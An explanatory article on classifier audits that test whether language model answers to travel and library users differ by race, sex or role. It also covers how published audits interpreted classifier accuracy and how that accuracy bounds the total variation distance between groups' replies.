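# Classifier Accuracy as Evidence of Demographic Bias in Language Model Responses

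## What is a classifier audit of language model responses?

A classifier audit tests for demographic bias in a language model, the kind of AI system that writes a chatbot's answers. An auditor collects the model's answers to users from different demographic groups, then trains a text classifier, a much simpler program, to guess each user's group from the answer alone. If the classifier is right clearly more often than expected by chance, the auditor takes that as a sign that the model answers the groups differently. Researchers have tested travel and library assistants this way.

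A classifier audit addresses the difficulty of comparing open-ended responses between groups. When a system makes decisions, such as approving loans, an auditor can subtract one group's approval rate from the other's. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) does this for résumé screening. Using 24,024 pairs of résumés per model, it reports a "callback gap", the percentage of White applicants who get a "yes" minus the percentage of Black applicants who do. But a three-day itinerary for New York, for example, contains no "yes" to count. Two itineraries will also differ in hundreds of words even when the same person asks the same question twice, because language models choose their words partly at random.

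In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) give an example of how unstable comparisons of responses across user names are. When a user asks for 5 projects in "ECE", which can mean education or engineering, ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering answers depends on which of two names the user has. When the user asks for "some" projects instead of "5", the mix is the same for both names. They conclude that one has to compare whole distributions of responses, and that statistical parity, the usual standard of equal rates across groups, only applies where there is a classification decision. A classifier audit supplies that decision itself, since the classifier's guesses can be counted as right or wrong whatever the responses are about.

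### The procedure, step by step

The auditor first writes prompts that differ in an identity cue, which is anything that signals the user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of cue: a first name in the chatbot's stored memory, a dialect, a history of earlier conversation, and an outright statement such as "User is a Black male". *Whose Journey Matters?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a travel audit, states ethnicity and gender outright, alongside details such as age, income and budget. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses names such as "Malik Robinson" to sign emails to a simulated librarian. The rest of the prompt either stays fixed or varies at random, independently of the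 cue. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), a German study of résumés that language models write for applicants, pairs each of 30 real job-matching profiles with each of 40 names, so every set of qualifications appears under every name.

The auditor next collects many responses, with 2,000 per model in the travel audit and about 2,500 in the library audit. The auditor then masks obvious identity words. Otherwise, a classifier could infer the user's sex from a greeting like "Dear Ms. Chen" without detecting anything of interest. The library audits therefore remove "Mr." and "Ms.", and the travel audit masks mentions of ethnicity and gender. Leininger and colleagues deleted names and contact details and, because German job titles are gendered, mapped *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*.

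To illustrate the remaining steps, suppose a library chatbot replies to ten users, five with female names and five with male names. X stands for the masked name.

| User's name | Reply | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Gladly, X. The catalogue lists two books. | Training |
| Female | Gladly, X. Try the archive. | Training |
| Female | Sure, X. The catalogue lists one book. | Training |
| Male | Sure, X. Try the catalogue. | Training |
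| Male | Sure, X. The archive lists two books. | Training |
| Male | Sure, X. Try the archive. | Training |
| Female | Gladly, X. The archive lists one book. | Held out |
| Female | Sure, X. Try the catalogue. | Held out |
| Male | Sure, X. The catalogue lists two books. | Held out |
| Male | Sure, X. The archive lists one book. | Held out |

A classifier works on numbers, so each reply has to become a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The usual recipe is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. In the version that Leininger and colleagues use, a word's value in a reply is

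tf × (ln(N / df) + 1)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in that reply, N is the number of replies in the collection, and df is the number of replies that contain the word. Take the six training replies. "The" occurs in all six, so each occurrence counts ln(6/6) + 1 = 1. "Sure" occurs in four and counts 1.41. "Gladly" occurs in only two and counts ln(6/2) + 1, or about 2.10. A word absent from a reply gets zero. Word order disappears altogether. Auditors also trim the vocabulary: the travel audit drops words that appear in more than 80% of replies or fewer than five times, and a later library audit, by Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, keeps only the 50 most frequent content words.

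The auditor then trains the classifier, most often a logistic regression, which is one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a weight for that word, adds up the results into a score s, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training means finding the weights that best fit the known groups of the training replies, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). Without the penalty, the weight on "gladly" in this example would grow without limit, because both training replies that contain the word went to women.

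Suppose training gives "gladly" a weight of 1.2, "sure" a weight of −0.8 and everything else a weight of zero. A reply with "gladly" then scores 1.2 × 2.10 = 2.52, which converts to a 93% probability that the user has a female name. A reply with "sure" scores −0.8 × 1.41 = −1.13, which converts to about 24%.

The four remaining replies are the held-out data, which are not used in training. A flexible enough classifier can memorise its training texts, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative. Here it gets both men and the woman with "gladly" right and the woman with "sure" wrong, so its accuracy is three out of four, or 75%.

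With four replies this means very little, since random guessing would do at least as well 5 times in 16. Real audits hold out far more replies for testing. Ren and colleagues train on 80% of the replies and test on 20%. Leininger and colleagues use the same proportions but split by applicant profile, so that the test résumés come from profiles that were not in the training data. The library audits use cross-validation, which repeats the split. They generate the replies in five runs of about 500, train on four runs, test on the fifth, and rotate until every run has been the test set once. They then average the five accuracies, which makes the result depend less on any single split.

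The auditor compares that accuracy with the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing. When groups are equally common, the chance level is one divided by the number of groups, so 50% for two, 25% for four and 16.7% for six. The margin over chance is the accuracy minus the chance level, which is 25 percentage points in the toy example. Equal group sizes matter because if 70% of the replies had gone to women, a classifier that always answered "woman" would be 70% accurate without using the text of the replies.

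Last, the auditor checks which words the classifier used to tell the groups apart. This is easy with logistic regression because the auditor can read the weight of each word directly, which is the main reason auditors accept such a crude representation of text. Ren and colleagues compare each group in turn with all the others and list the 20 words with the largest weights. The library audits fit a fresh regression and keep a word only if it passes a strict significance test and a one-unit increase in its TF-IDF value at least doubles or at least halves the odds of belonging to a group.

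### Why success is supposed to mean something

Wang and colleagues reason that if outputs differ systematically between groups, "a classifier should be able to infer the user's group membership" from the text, and if the outputs are equivalent, its accuracy should stay close to random guessing. The travel audit is based on the same premise, that the more two sets of texts differ, the more easily a basic classifier can tell them apart.

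The second half of that conditional is the solid one. Suppose the model draws its replies from exactly the same distribution whether the user is a man or a woman. Then any given reply is as likely to have gone to one as to the other, and with equal numbers of both, a guess based on it will be right half the time. No cleverness in the classifier changes this, because the reply contains nothing to be clever about. So if a classifier does beat guessing on held-out data, by more than luck would explain, the distributions cannot be the same. (How far apart they are has an exact measure, the total variation distance.)

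The first half is weaker because a difference may exist that this classifier cannot detect from these word counts. Wang and colleagues reduce the risk by running a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees alongside the logistic regression, but all three use the same word counts.

A classifier audit tests for demographic parity, which holds when the distribution of outputs is the same for every group. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) classifies it as a group notion of fairness, which for a chatbot means comparing its responses to different groups given similar prompts. The 2025 library audit explicitly describes its classifiers as tests of demographic parity. The condition is strict for free text because any systematic difference in wording violates it, even a difference in how often responses use "gladly" or "sure".

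### Where the method comes from

The experimental half of the design comes from labour economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names needed to send about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. Studies like this are called correspondence audits. In later ones, researchers wrote to human librarians under different names, and the library audits of chatbots take their emails from those studies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026)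 describes how the same approach was extended to tests of language models' advice, hiring emails and salary recommendations.

The classifier comes from research on the internal workings of neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of image-recognition networks, layer by layer, to measure whether information about some factor was present at each point. They compared these "probes" to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, extended earlier work on probing sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent sentences, and tested the embeddings for ten simple linguistic properties. If a classifier can tell from the numbers whether the main verb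 is in the past tense, then the embedding stores the tense in readable form. Conneau and colleagues also balanced their classes and controlled for confounding factors such as sentence length, and a bias audit needs the same precautions.

A known weakness of probing is that a successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not whether the network uses it (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). An audit classifies the finished text, so the concern is instead that a classifier weighing fifty word frequencies at once may pick up a pattern that no user would notice or be affected by.

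### From "predictable" to "harmful"

So high accuracy alone does not show bias. That conclusion depends on further claims, which are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

The classifier shows directly that the group can be predicted from the responses. If the test data were properly held out and accuracy exceeds chance by more than luck could explain, the argument above implies that the responses differ between groups. Some researchers draw no further conclusion. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets accuracy as "separability", with values near 50% meaning few distinguishable differences between two groups' texts and values near 100% meaning texts that are highly specific to each group.

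Whether an audit can show that the identity cue caused the difference depends on how the prompts were produced. In a log of real conversations, men and women may ask about different things, so a classifier could tell their responses apart even if the model ignored the user's sex. Randomly assigning the cue solves this problem, as it did for Bertrand and Mullainathan. But a cue is only a stand-in for a group. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that they measured the effect of how a name sounds, and they checked whether their names might also have signalled social class. Over 14.8 million prompts, Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue shifted a language model's answers relative to a prompt without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the shifts from different kinds of cue for the same group correlated at only about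 0.66. The shifts depended more on how a prompt signalled identity than on which identity it signalled, so an effect of "Tyrone" in the prompt is weak evidence about how the model treats Black users in general.

A difference that the cue caused may still be justified. No classifier can settle that, because it requires a standard for what the answers ought to be. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies assume a model's output should be independent of the user's social group without stating the values behind the assumption. Tonneau and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers, in their set-up, should not depend on race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. They can therefore count any gap between groups as bias. Many ordinary requests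 are less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues regard a more formal tone towards some kinds of library patron as good professional manners, and Eloundou and colleagues see arguments both for and against adapting answers to what a name suggests about the user. Sex and race are protected attributes, meaning that unequal treatment based on them is legally or ethically suspect. Such treatment needs a stronger justification, but it may still be justified in some cases.

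Whether a difference in responses is harmful is a separate question. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish representational harms, such as stereotyping or derogatory language, from allocational harms, where one group gets fewer resources or opportunities. Eloundou and colleagues measure answer quality and harmful stereotypes separately from differences in general. They count advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor as a harmful stereotype. A story whose hero shares the user's gender is also a difference, but it may not be harmful.

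Whether a detectable difference does harm also depends on the setting. In the German résumé study, classifiers could reliably tell résumés written for female names from those written for male names, even after neutralising, while the signal separating Turkish from German names was comparatively weak. The words that gave gender away were formally neutral, and an applicant might see nothing wrong with them. Leininger and colleagues worry that, at the next stage, an automated screening system could pick up the same signal from a supposedly anonymous résumé. In the library example, the model says "gladly" to some women and "sure" to the men, and it is hard to name anybody who is worse off as a result.

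## What have audits of travel and library assistants found?

In the travel audit, a classifier could often tell a user's ethnicity or gender from the itinerary. In the library audits, classifiers could rarely tell a patron's race or sex from the reply, but they could often tell a professor from an undergraduate. The researchers' conclusions follow these accuracies less closely than one might expect. The travel researchers first concluded that their figures showed no bias, and later that the same figures did show bias. Across all the studies, classifiers beat chance by the most when predicting a library patron's role at the university, and the library researchers attributed this result to good professional manners.

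### Travel planning

The travel audit collected 2,000 responses from each of three open models, Google's Gemma-2-9b and Meta's Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b. Every request instructed the model to be a helpful, respectful and honest travel assistant and explained that the user was travelling alone and wanted help planning attractions. It also gave the user's gender, ethnicity, age, education and income, along with the length of stay, destination, season, budget, and whether the user had visited before. The researchers chose all ten details at random.

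The researchers drew travellers' traits at random, which produced some odd combinations. In their printed example, a young African American woman without a bachelor's degree has a low income but a high budget, and wants to spend one to three days in New York. The model's reply begins by repeating her age, ethnicity, gender and income. It then suggests Central Park, the Metropolitan Museum and Times Square, with dinners at places like Shake Shack and Joe's Pizza, and prices a "budget-friendly hotel or hostel" despite her high budget. Apart from the greeting, which the researchers' masking is meant to neutralise, little in the plan indicates her ethnicity. The cheap hotel may well be a response to her income, but that would not help a classifier guess her ethnicity, because the researchers drew income and ethnicity independently.

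The researchers tested the classifiers on a fifth of the responses. They trained some classifiers on the full text and others only on function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "might" that people use whatever the subject. The last column of the table shows each percentage as a number of correct guesses.

| Guessing | Words used | Accuracy | Chance level | Margin (points) | Correct out of 1,200 |
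|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, four groups | Full text | 50.08% | 25% | 25.08 | 601 |
| Gender, three groups | Full text | 60.83% | 33.33% | 27.50 | 730 |
| Ethnicity, four groups | Function words | 27.92% | 25% | 2.92 | 335 |
| Gender, three groups | Function words | 44.25% | 33.33% | 10.92 | 531 |

With the full text, the classifier identified a user's ethnicity about twice as often as guessing would. With function words alone, it got 335 right, where guessing would get about 300. Removing the content words left about 12% of the classifier's margin over guessing for ethnicity and about 40% for gender. The classifier therefore identified ethnicity mostly from the subject matter of the itinerary, such as the recommended neighbourhoods and dishes. It relied on phrasing more for gender than for ethnicity.

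All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 1,200, a fifth of the 6,000 responses. Three of them do not correspond to whole numbers out of 400, a fifth of one model's responses. The published figures therefore describe the three models together, either as one pooled test or as an average of three. They do not show whether all three models treat ethnic groups differently or one model produces most of the effect. This matters because a travel company would deploy only one model.

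### One set of figures, two verdicts

In the first version of their travel audit, *Are Large Language Models Ready for Travel Planning?* (October 2024), Ren, Yao and colleagues concluded that the models showed no racial or gender bias. Their full-text classifiers told the groups apart much better than chance, but they attributed this to itineraries that matched cultural expectations about each group. To set those expectations aside, they also tested classifiers on function words alone. The groups were then much harder to distinguish, and the researchers found no disrespectful language.

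The revised version reports the same full-text accuracies to two decimal places but draws the opposite conclusion. The researchers now write that the models "exhibit ethnic and gender bias when functioning as travel planning assistants" and recommend that developers and travel companies take steps to reduce it.

The change is not based on any new measurement of accuracy, but the revised version drops the function-word test. The remaining results still appear under the heading "Full Text Analysis", although there is no longer a second analysis to distinguish them from. The revised version reports that accuracy for ethnicity was double the chance level, but omits that it fell to within three points of chance when the classifier could see only grammatical words.

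The revised version also defines bias explicitly and broadly. On its definition, a model shows identity bias if it systematically gives different travel recommendations to users who differ only in ethnicity or gender. If one accepts this definition, a large margin in a randomised design is almost conclusive evidence of bias. The revised version also counts as stereotype bias the recommendations that Ren and colleagues had set aside in 2024 as cultural expectation, such as soul food for African American users or Chinatown for Asian users.

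The revision also uses two theories from social science to argue that a model trained on human writing will reproduce human social categories. Social identity theory holds that people favour their own group and are biased against others, often without noticing. Sociotechnical systems theory treats a technology as inseparable from the society that builds and uses it. These theories could explain why itineraries might differ by ethnicity, but they aren't further evidence that they do. Whether such a difference counts as bias still depends on the definition of bias.

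Neither verdict fits all of the evidence well. The 2024 verdict relies on a test that cannot detect the most obvious possible bias, which is in the places a model recommends. If a model steers Black visitors to Harlem and everyone else to the Upper East Side, deleting the place names from the text hides the steering. Even apart from this flaw, the test supports the verdict better for ethnicity than for gender, where the function-word classifier was still almost 11 points above chance.

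The later verdict has a different weakness, which is that its definition of bias concerns recommendations, while the classifier responds to any difference in wording, including how warmly the reply greets the user. The researchers illustrate bias with a model that offers luxury hotels to White users and budget hotels to African American or Asian users, but the findings they report are about neighbourhoods, food, safety advice and tone, not room prices. They also acknowledge that some of the differences could be useful, for instance to travellers who want food connected to their heritage or to women travelling alone who want safety advice, a view that would also fit the 2024 version.

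One finding in the revision depends much less on how one defines bias. The classifier's only role was to show the researchers which words it relied on. When they looked these up, they found that the models had invented restaurants named after Ben Caldwell, who in reality founded an arts centre in Los Angeles. A false recommendation is a defect whatever one thinks of personalisation, and all 73 of these listings appeared in responses to African American users.

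The revised study, by Ren, Xu, Yao and Cole, was published online in *Current Issues in Tourism* on 29 December 2025, according to the 2026 library audit by Wang and colleagues. The 2024 version was by Ren, Yao, Cole and Haining Wang. Wang is also the first author of both library audits, so the travel and library studies are closely related. In the 2025 library audit, Wang and colleagues cite the travel study and thank Ren for discussing how their protocol might apply to travel planning.

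### Academic libraries

The July 2025 library audit tested six models. The commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others were small open models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B. Each model produced 2,500 replies, except Gemini, which had 1,976 after the researchers removed duplicates and failed responses.

Each simulated patron asked for help finding material on a topic in the library's special collections, asked how the university's sports teams got their name, or asked for the city's population in 1963 and 1993. The researchers filled in the details from a list of thirty American research libraries, and the model played a librarian at one of them.

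The emails signalled sex and race only through the signature. Wang and colleagues drew first names from American birth records, separately for men and women, and surnames from the 2010 census, which gives the racial make-up of the people who bear each name. They then assigned each patron a race at random in line with those proportions, and kept drawing until all twelve combinations of sex and race were equally common. As a result, a few patrons named Wang were labelled White or Black, though nothing in their emails indicated this. One of the six categories was "Two or More Races", which a surname can hardly signal. So even if a model reacted strongly to the race a name suggests, the classifier could predict the assigned race only imperfectly from its responses.

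The patron's role was much easier to identify because each email ended with a bracketed line stating it, such as "User type: Undergraduate student". The six roles were undergraduate, graduate student, faculty, staff, alumni and outside user.

The table shows the lowest and highest margins over chance, in percentage points, among the three classifiers the researchers ran on each model's replies. Chance is 16.67% for race and for role, and 50% for sex.

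| Model | Race or ethnicity | Sex | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.97 to 1.93 | 1.96 to 5.00 | 10.05 to 11.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.37 to 1.37 | 0.52 to 1.40 | 4.61 to 6.97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.31 to 1.09 | 0.28 to 1.72 | 6.33 to 13.85 |
| GPT-4o | −0.95 to −0.23 | −0.04 to 0.72 | 12.09 to 12.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 to 2.33 | −0.36 to 0.68 | 32.97 to 37.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.32 to 0.24 | 0.15 to 1.85 | 17.62 to 25.43 |

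Of the eighteen tests for race, only the logistic regression on Llama-3.1's replies passed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, with an accuracy of 18.60%. The decision trees had a slightly larger margin on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, but their accuracy varied more from run to run and did not pass. For sex, the logistic regression on Llama-3.1 was again the only test to pass, with an accuracy of 55.00%, and the researchers traced this result to how the model opens its emails. For role, seventeen of the eighteen tests passed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, the decision trees picked the right role out of six 54.40% of the time, more than three times the chance level.

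Wang and colleagues conclude that the models treat racial groups equitably, that one model shows a minor stereotype about women, and that the differences by role reflect "professional norms rather than discriminatory treatment". In their view, a model that writes more about research to a professor than to an undergraduate is doing what a good librarian does. They concede that this could make some patrons, such as staff and outside users, feel less welcome, and they leave each library to decide how much adaptation it wants.

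Researchers took a margin of about 25 points for ethnicity as evidence of bias in the revised travel study, but took a margin of almost 38 points for role as evidence of competence in the library study. These judgments can be consistent, because ethnicity is a protected attribute and being a graduate student is not, and a university library may have good reasons to serve readers differently according to their role. But the size of the margin played almost no part in either judgment. The researchers based their interpretations on which attribute the classifier was guessing and which words revealed it.

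The race result is also worded more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. In the findings, the researchers report "no compelling evidence" that replies vary by race. In the abstract they report no evidence, and in the conclusion they write that the models "do not introduce demographic bias" when they act as helpful librarians. The wording in the findings describes the table fairly, but the conclusion's claim about what the models do goes well beyond what three classifiers can find in word counts.

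Wang and colleagues contrast their result with audits of human librarians, several of which found that patrons with African American, Arab or African names got worse service. The contrast is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the audits measured whether answers were complete, helpful and courteous, which the classifiers do not measure. Second, Wang and colleagues seem to misreport one of the audits in their 2025 paper. They say there that Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu (2023) found the least helpful service for an African name and the most comprehensive for an East Asian one. In their 2026 follow-up, they describe the same audit as finding largely equitable service, and attribute a result much like the earlier one to Hamer's 2021 study of English academic libraries.

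### Public libraries and a more modest claim

The 2026 follow-up drops the commercial models and keeps the three small open ones, because a library could run these on its own computers. It also drops the analysis of role. It adds a second setting, in which the model plays a librarian in one of fifty Californian county library systems. The patrons need help to print, sign and return a form, upload a résumé for a job application, or get back into an email account after forgetting the password. Wang and colleagues again collected 2,500 replies per model in each setting.

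In the public library setting, no classifier distinguished men from women, or one racial group from another, well enough to pass the significance threshold. The largest margin for race in either setting was 3.09 points, for Ministral's public library replies. In the academic setting, Llama-3.1 stood out again for sex, with margins of 3.64 points for the logistic regression and 5.76 for the decision trees.

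This probably doesn't independently confirm the 2025 result for Llama-3.1, because the researchers very likely analysed largely the same academic replies a second time. For all three models, the two papers report the same average length for the academic replies and the same confidence interval, to the word. The share of women whom Llama-3.1 greets with "dear" differs by a tenth of a percentage point. However, the papers give slightly different descriptions of how surnames were drawn.

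If so, the comparison also shows how much the margins move when mainly the analysis changes. The classifiers for Llama-3.1 used 120 words in 2025 and 50 in 2026. The margin for sex fell from 5.00 to 3.64 points with logistic regression and rose from 2.32 to 5.76 with decision trees. For race, the logistic regression margin fell from 1.93 to 0.53 points, and the only significant racial difference in the 2025 audit disappeared. Margins of two or three points in these studies are evidently sensitive to analytic choices unrelated to how the model treats people.

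The larger change is that the researchers now draw a conclusion about what the classifiers could detect, rather than about whether the models are fair, although the main racial finding is the same as in 2025. They now call their protocol "a necessary first screen for demographic bias, not a sufficient test of equitable service". They point out that two replies may use the same words equally often while one is more accurate, goes deeper or recommends better sources. They also stress that race was only implied by a name, in emails written in standard English, so the models "may not have engaged any stereotypes".

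### Why the travel and library results differ

The travel and library studies differ in too many ways besides the assistant's role to show that language models are biased as travel agents and fair as librarians. The travel prompts state the user's ethnicity and gender, while the library emails leave both to be guessed from a name. Within the library audit, the margins are by far the largest for the attribute that the prompt states outright. Tonneau and colleagues' comparison of identity cues, described in the previous section, likewise found that the way a prompt signals identity matters a great deal.

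The tasks also differ in how much their answers can vary. A model writing an itinerary can choose from thousands of restaurants, but the population of a city in 1963 has one correct answer, and the steps for attaching a file to an email are much the same for everybody. A model therefore has far more room to adapt its response to a user's ethnicity when it writes an itinerary.

The classifiers also differed in vocabulary. The travel classifier could use all but the very rarest and most common words, including revealing ones such as the name of a single neighbourhood. The library classifiers used between 50 and 120 common words. If a librarian model recommended a particular book or archive mostly to Black patrons, its title would probably not be among those words.

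An audit that stated race outright in library emails, or signalled it only by name in travel requests, would help separate these explanations. None of the four texts reports such an audit.

### Other audits and newer models

Classifier audits of travel and library assistants appear to come almost entirely from this one circle of researchers. The most similar independent work is the German study of résumés by Leininger and colleagues, in which classifiers detected a reliable gender signal and a weaker ethnic one. Names were the cue in that study, as in the library emails, so names alone can produce detectable differences when the task is open-ended.

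Like the library audits, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT compared responses to users with different names, but it used a language model to judge them. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the quality of GPT-4o-mini's responses did not differ significantly between names associated with different genders or races, and the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1% for every model except the older GPT-3.5-turbo. These findings are consistent with the library results, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

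Another group has audited travel chatbots by measuring the recommendations directly. They built 216 traveller profiles that varied by country of origin, age, gender identity and trip theme, and collected 6,480 destination suggestions from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They then tested for six kinds of bias, including a preference for popular places and a tendency to stereotype, using references such as tourism rankings. This kind of audit needs a separate measure for each bias, so it can miss unanticipated differences that a classifier could detect. But its results are easier to interpret. For example, a finding that a chatbot suggests only the most popular destinations to certain travellers shows how their advice differs.

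The models in the travel and library audits are all out of date. The travel audit tested only models from 2024, and the newest model in the library audit is the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview of May 2025. Newer models may adapt more to what they know about a user, or less, and we can't tell which from accuracies measured on older ones. Because models change, Wang and colleagues recommend that libraries repeat the audit regularly.

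## What does accuracy above chance establish mathematically?

The accuracies in the travel and library audits are hard to compare directly. A classifier choosing between two sexes was correct for 55.00% of Llama-3.1's library replies, while one choosing among four ethnic groups was correct for 50.08% of the travel itineraries. The ethnicity result is much stronger despite its lower accuracy, because that classifier had more groups to choose from. A short calculation puts both results on one scale by converting each accuracy into a minimum for the total variation distance between the groups' replies.

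### Two equally common groups

Suppose a library chatbot only ever gives four replies, with these frequencies.

| Reply | To women | To men |
|---|---|---|
| Gladly. Try the catalogue. | 30% | 10% |
| Gladly. Try the archive. | 30% | 20% |
| Sure. Try the catalogue. | 20% | 30% |
| Sure. Try the archive. | 20% | 40% |

For any yes-or-no property of a reply, such as whether it begins with "Gladly", we can compare the share of replies to women that have it with the share of replies to men that do. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between these shares for any property. Here "Gladly" gives the largest difference, 60% against 30%, so the distance is 0.30. Adding up the differences in the four rows, ignoring their signs, and halving the total gives the same number. The distance is 0 if women and men get every reply equally often, and 1 if no reply ever goes to both.

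The distance is therefore an upper bound on every gap like the "callback" gap, whatever an auditor counts. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that two groups' rates of positive automated decisions cannot differ by more than the distance between the groups' data.

The link to accuracy takes only a few steps. Any method of guessing divides the possible replies into those for which it guesses "woman" and those for which it guesses "man". Call the "woman" set W. Let P(W) be the share of women's replies that fall in W, and Q(W) the share of men's replies that do. The method is right about a fraction P(W) of the women and 1 − Q(W) of the men. If the groups are equally common, its overall accuracy A is the average of the two:

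A = ½ P(W) + ½ (1 − Q(W)) = ½ + ½ (P(W) − Q(W))

The difference P(W) − Q(W) is a gap in one yes-or-no property, so it cannot exceed TV. The best possible accuracy is therefore

(1 + TV) / 2

A guesser reaches this limit by always naming the group that gets the reply more often. In the example, that means guessing "woman" for "Gladly" and "man" for "Sure", which is right for 60% of the women and 70% of the men, or 65% overall. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026), a paper on numerical algorithms, states the limit for any algorithm that must guess from one sample which of two distributions it came from. The limit would apply equally to a human expert or a much more powerful language model.

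An auditor of a real chatbot cannot fill in a table like this one, because the model can write an astronomical number of different replies and most of them never occur twice. But the auditor does have a classifier's accuracy, and turning the inequality round gives

TV ≥ 2A − 1

A classifier with 60% accuracy on the example would prove that the distance is at least 0.20, while the actual distance is 0.30. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* that the gap between the bound and the true distance is exactly twice the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the best possible accuracy. They use the bound to check how closely computer-generated data resemble real data. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same inequality for image-generating networks.

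Building the best guesser requires knowing how likely each reply is in each group. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), which is about removing group information from data, uses a model that can calculate these likelihoods exactly. Ordinary training methods, like those in the travel and library audits, produce a guesser that may not be the best, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy.

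The formula also holds only if the two groups are equally common. If 70% of replies went to women, a classifier that always answered "woman" would appear to prove a distance of 0.40, even if the true distance were zero. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) gives a version that works for any group sizes, which adds the accuracies on the two groups and subtracts 1. For the classifier that always answers "woman", this gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

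Llama-3.1's library replies show how much the bound depends on the guesser. Wang and colleagues report that the word "dear" appeared in 66.2% of the replies to women and 48.4% of the replies to men, which implies a distance of about 0.18. Guessing "woman" whenever a reply contained "dear" would have been right 58.9% of the time. The trained classifier was right only 55.00% of the time, even though it could use "dear" and 119 other words. The penalty on large weights and the noise from the other words probably lowered its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found "dear" by searching the same replies, so 0.18 is somewhat inflated, but it still suggests that the classifier's bound of 0.10 understates the difference.

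### More than two groups

With several groups, each pair has its own distance, and the accuracy gives a minimum for the average of these distances. Suppose there are k equally common groups, and let any one of them be the reference group. The classifier sorts every reply into one of k bins, one for each group. Its accuracy on a group is the share of that group's replies that land in the group's own bin. This share can exceed the share of the reference group's replies in the same bin by at most the distance between the two groups, because that distance is the largest gap any property can produce.

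Now add this up over all k groups. The accuracies add up to kA. The reference group's shares add up to 1, because each of its replies lands in exactly one bin. So

kA ≤ 1 + (the sum of the distances from the reference group to the others)

and, since there are k − 1 other groups,

average distance ≥ (kA − 1) / (k − 1)

For two groups, this is again 2A − 1. The fraction also equals chance-corrected accuracy, which is the margin over chance divided by the largest possible margin. Accuracy halfway between chance and perfect therefore implies an average distance of at least 0.5. *Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability* (Pinelis, 2017) proves a bound that gives the same minimum for the average over all pairs of groups, and shows that some cases meet it exactly.

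The best possible accuracy determines the distance exactly only when there are two groups. With three or more, very different patterns of treatment can lead to the same accuracy, as the following three invented travel assistants, each serving four groups, show.

| What the assistant does | Best possible accuracy | Average distance over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each group its own special itinerary a third of the time, and everybody the same one otherwise | 50% | 0.33 |
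| Always gives one group a different itinerary and treats the other three alike | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always gives one itinerary to two of the groups and another to the other two | 50% | 0.67 |

The classifier's accuracy for ethnicity in the travel audit is almost exactly 50%. A model could produce this result if its responses differed slightly among all four groups, or if they differed for one group but were alike for the other three. Ren and colleagues report one accuracy for all four groups together. A table of how often the classifier mistook each group for each of the others would help distinguish these possibilities.

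### The published results on one scale

Michel and Näf point out, following work by the statistician Jerome Friedman, that two collections of real data almost never come from exactly the same distribution. With enough data and a good enough classifier, an auditor will nearly always detect some difference, so it is more useful to know how large the difference is than whether one exists. The next table converts the audits' main results. It treats each measured accuracy as the classifier's true accuracy, although a fresh set of replies would give a slightly different figure.

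| Guessing | Groups | Accuracy | Margin over chance (points) | Minimum average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role, library (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 6 | 54.40% | 37.73 | 0.45 |
| Gender, travel | 3 | 60.83% | 27.50 | 0.41 |
| Ethnicity, travel | 4 | 50.08% | 25.08 | 0.33 |
| Sex, library (Llama-3.1) | 2 | 55.00% | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| Race, library (Llama-3.1) | 6 | 18.60% | 1.93 | 0.02 |

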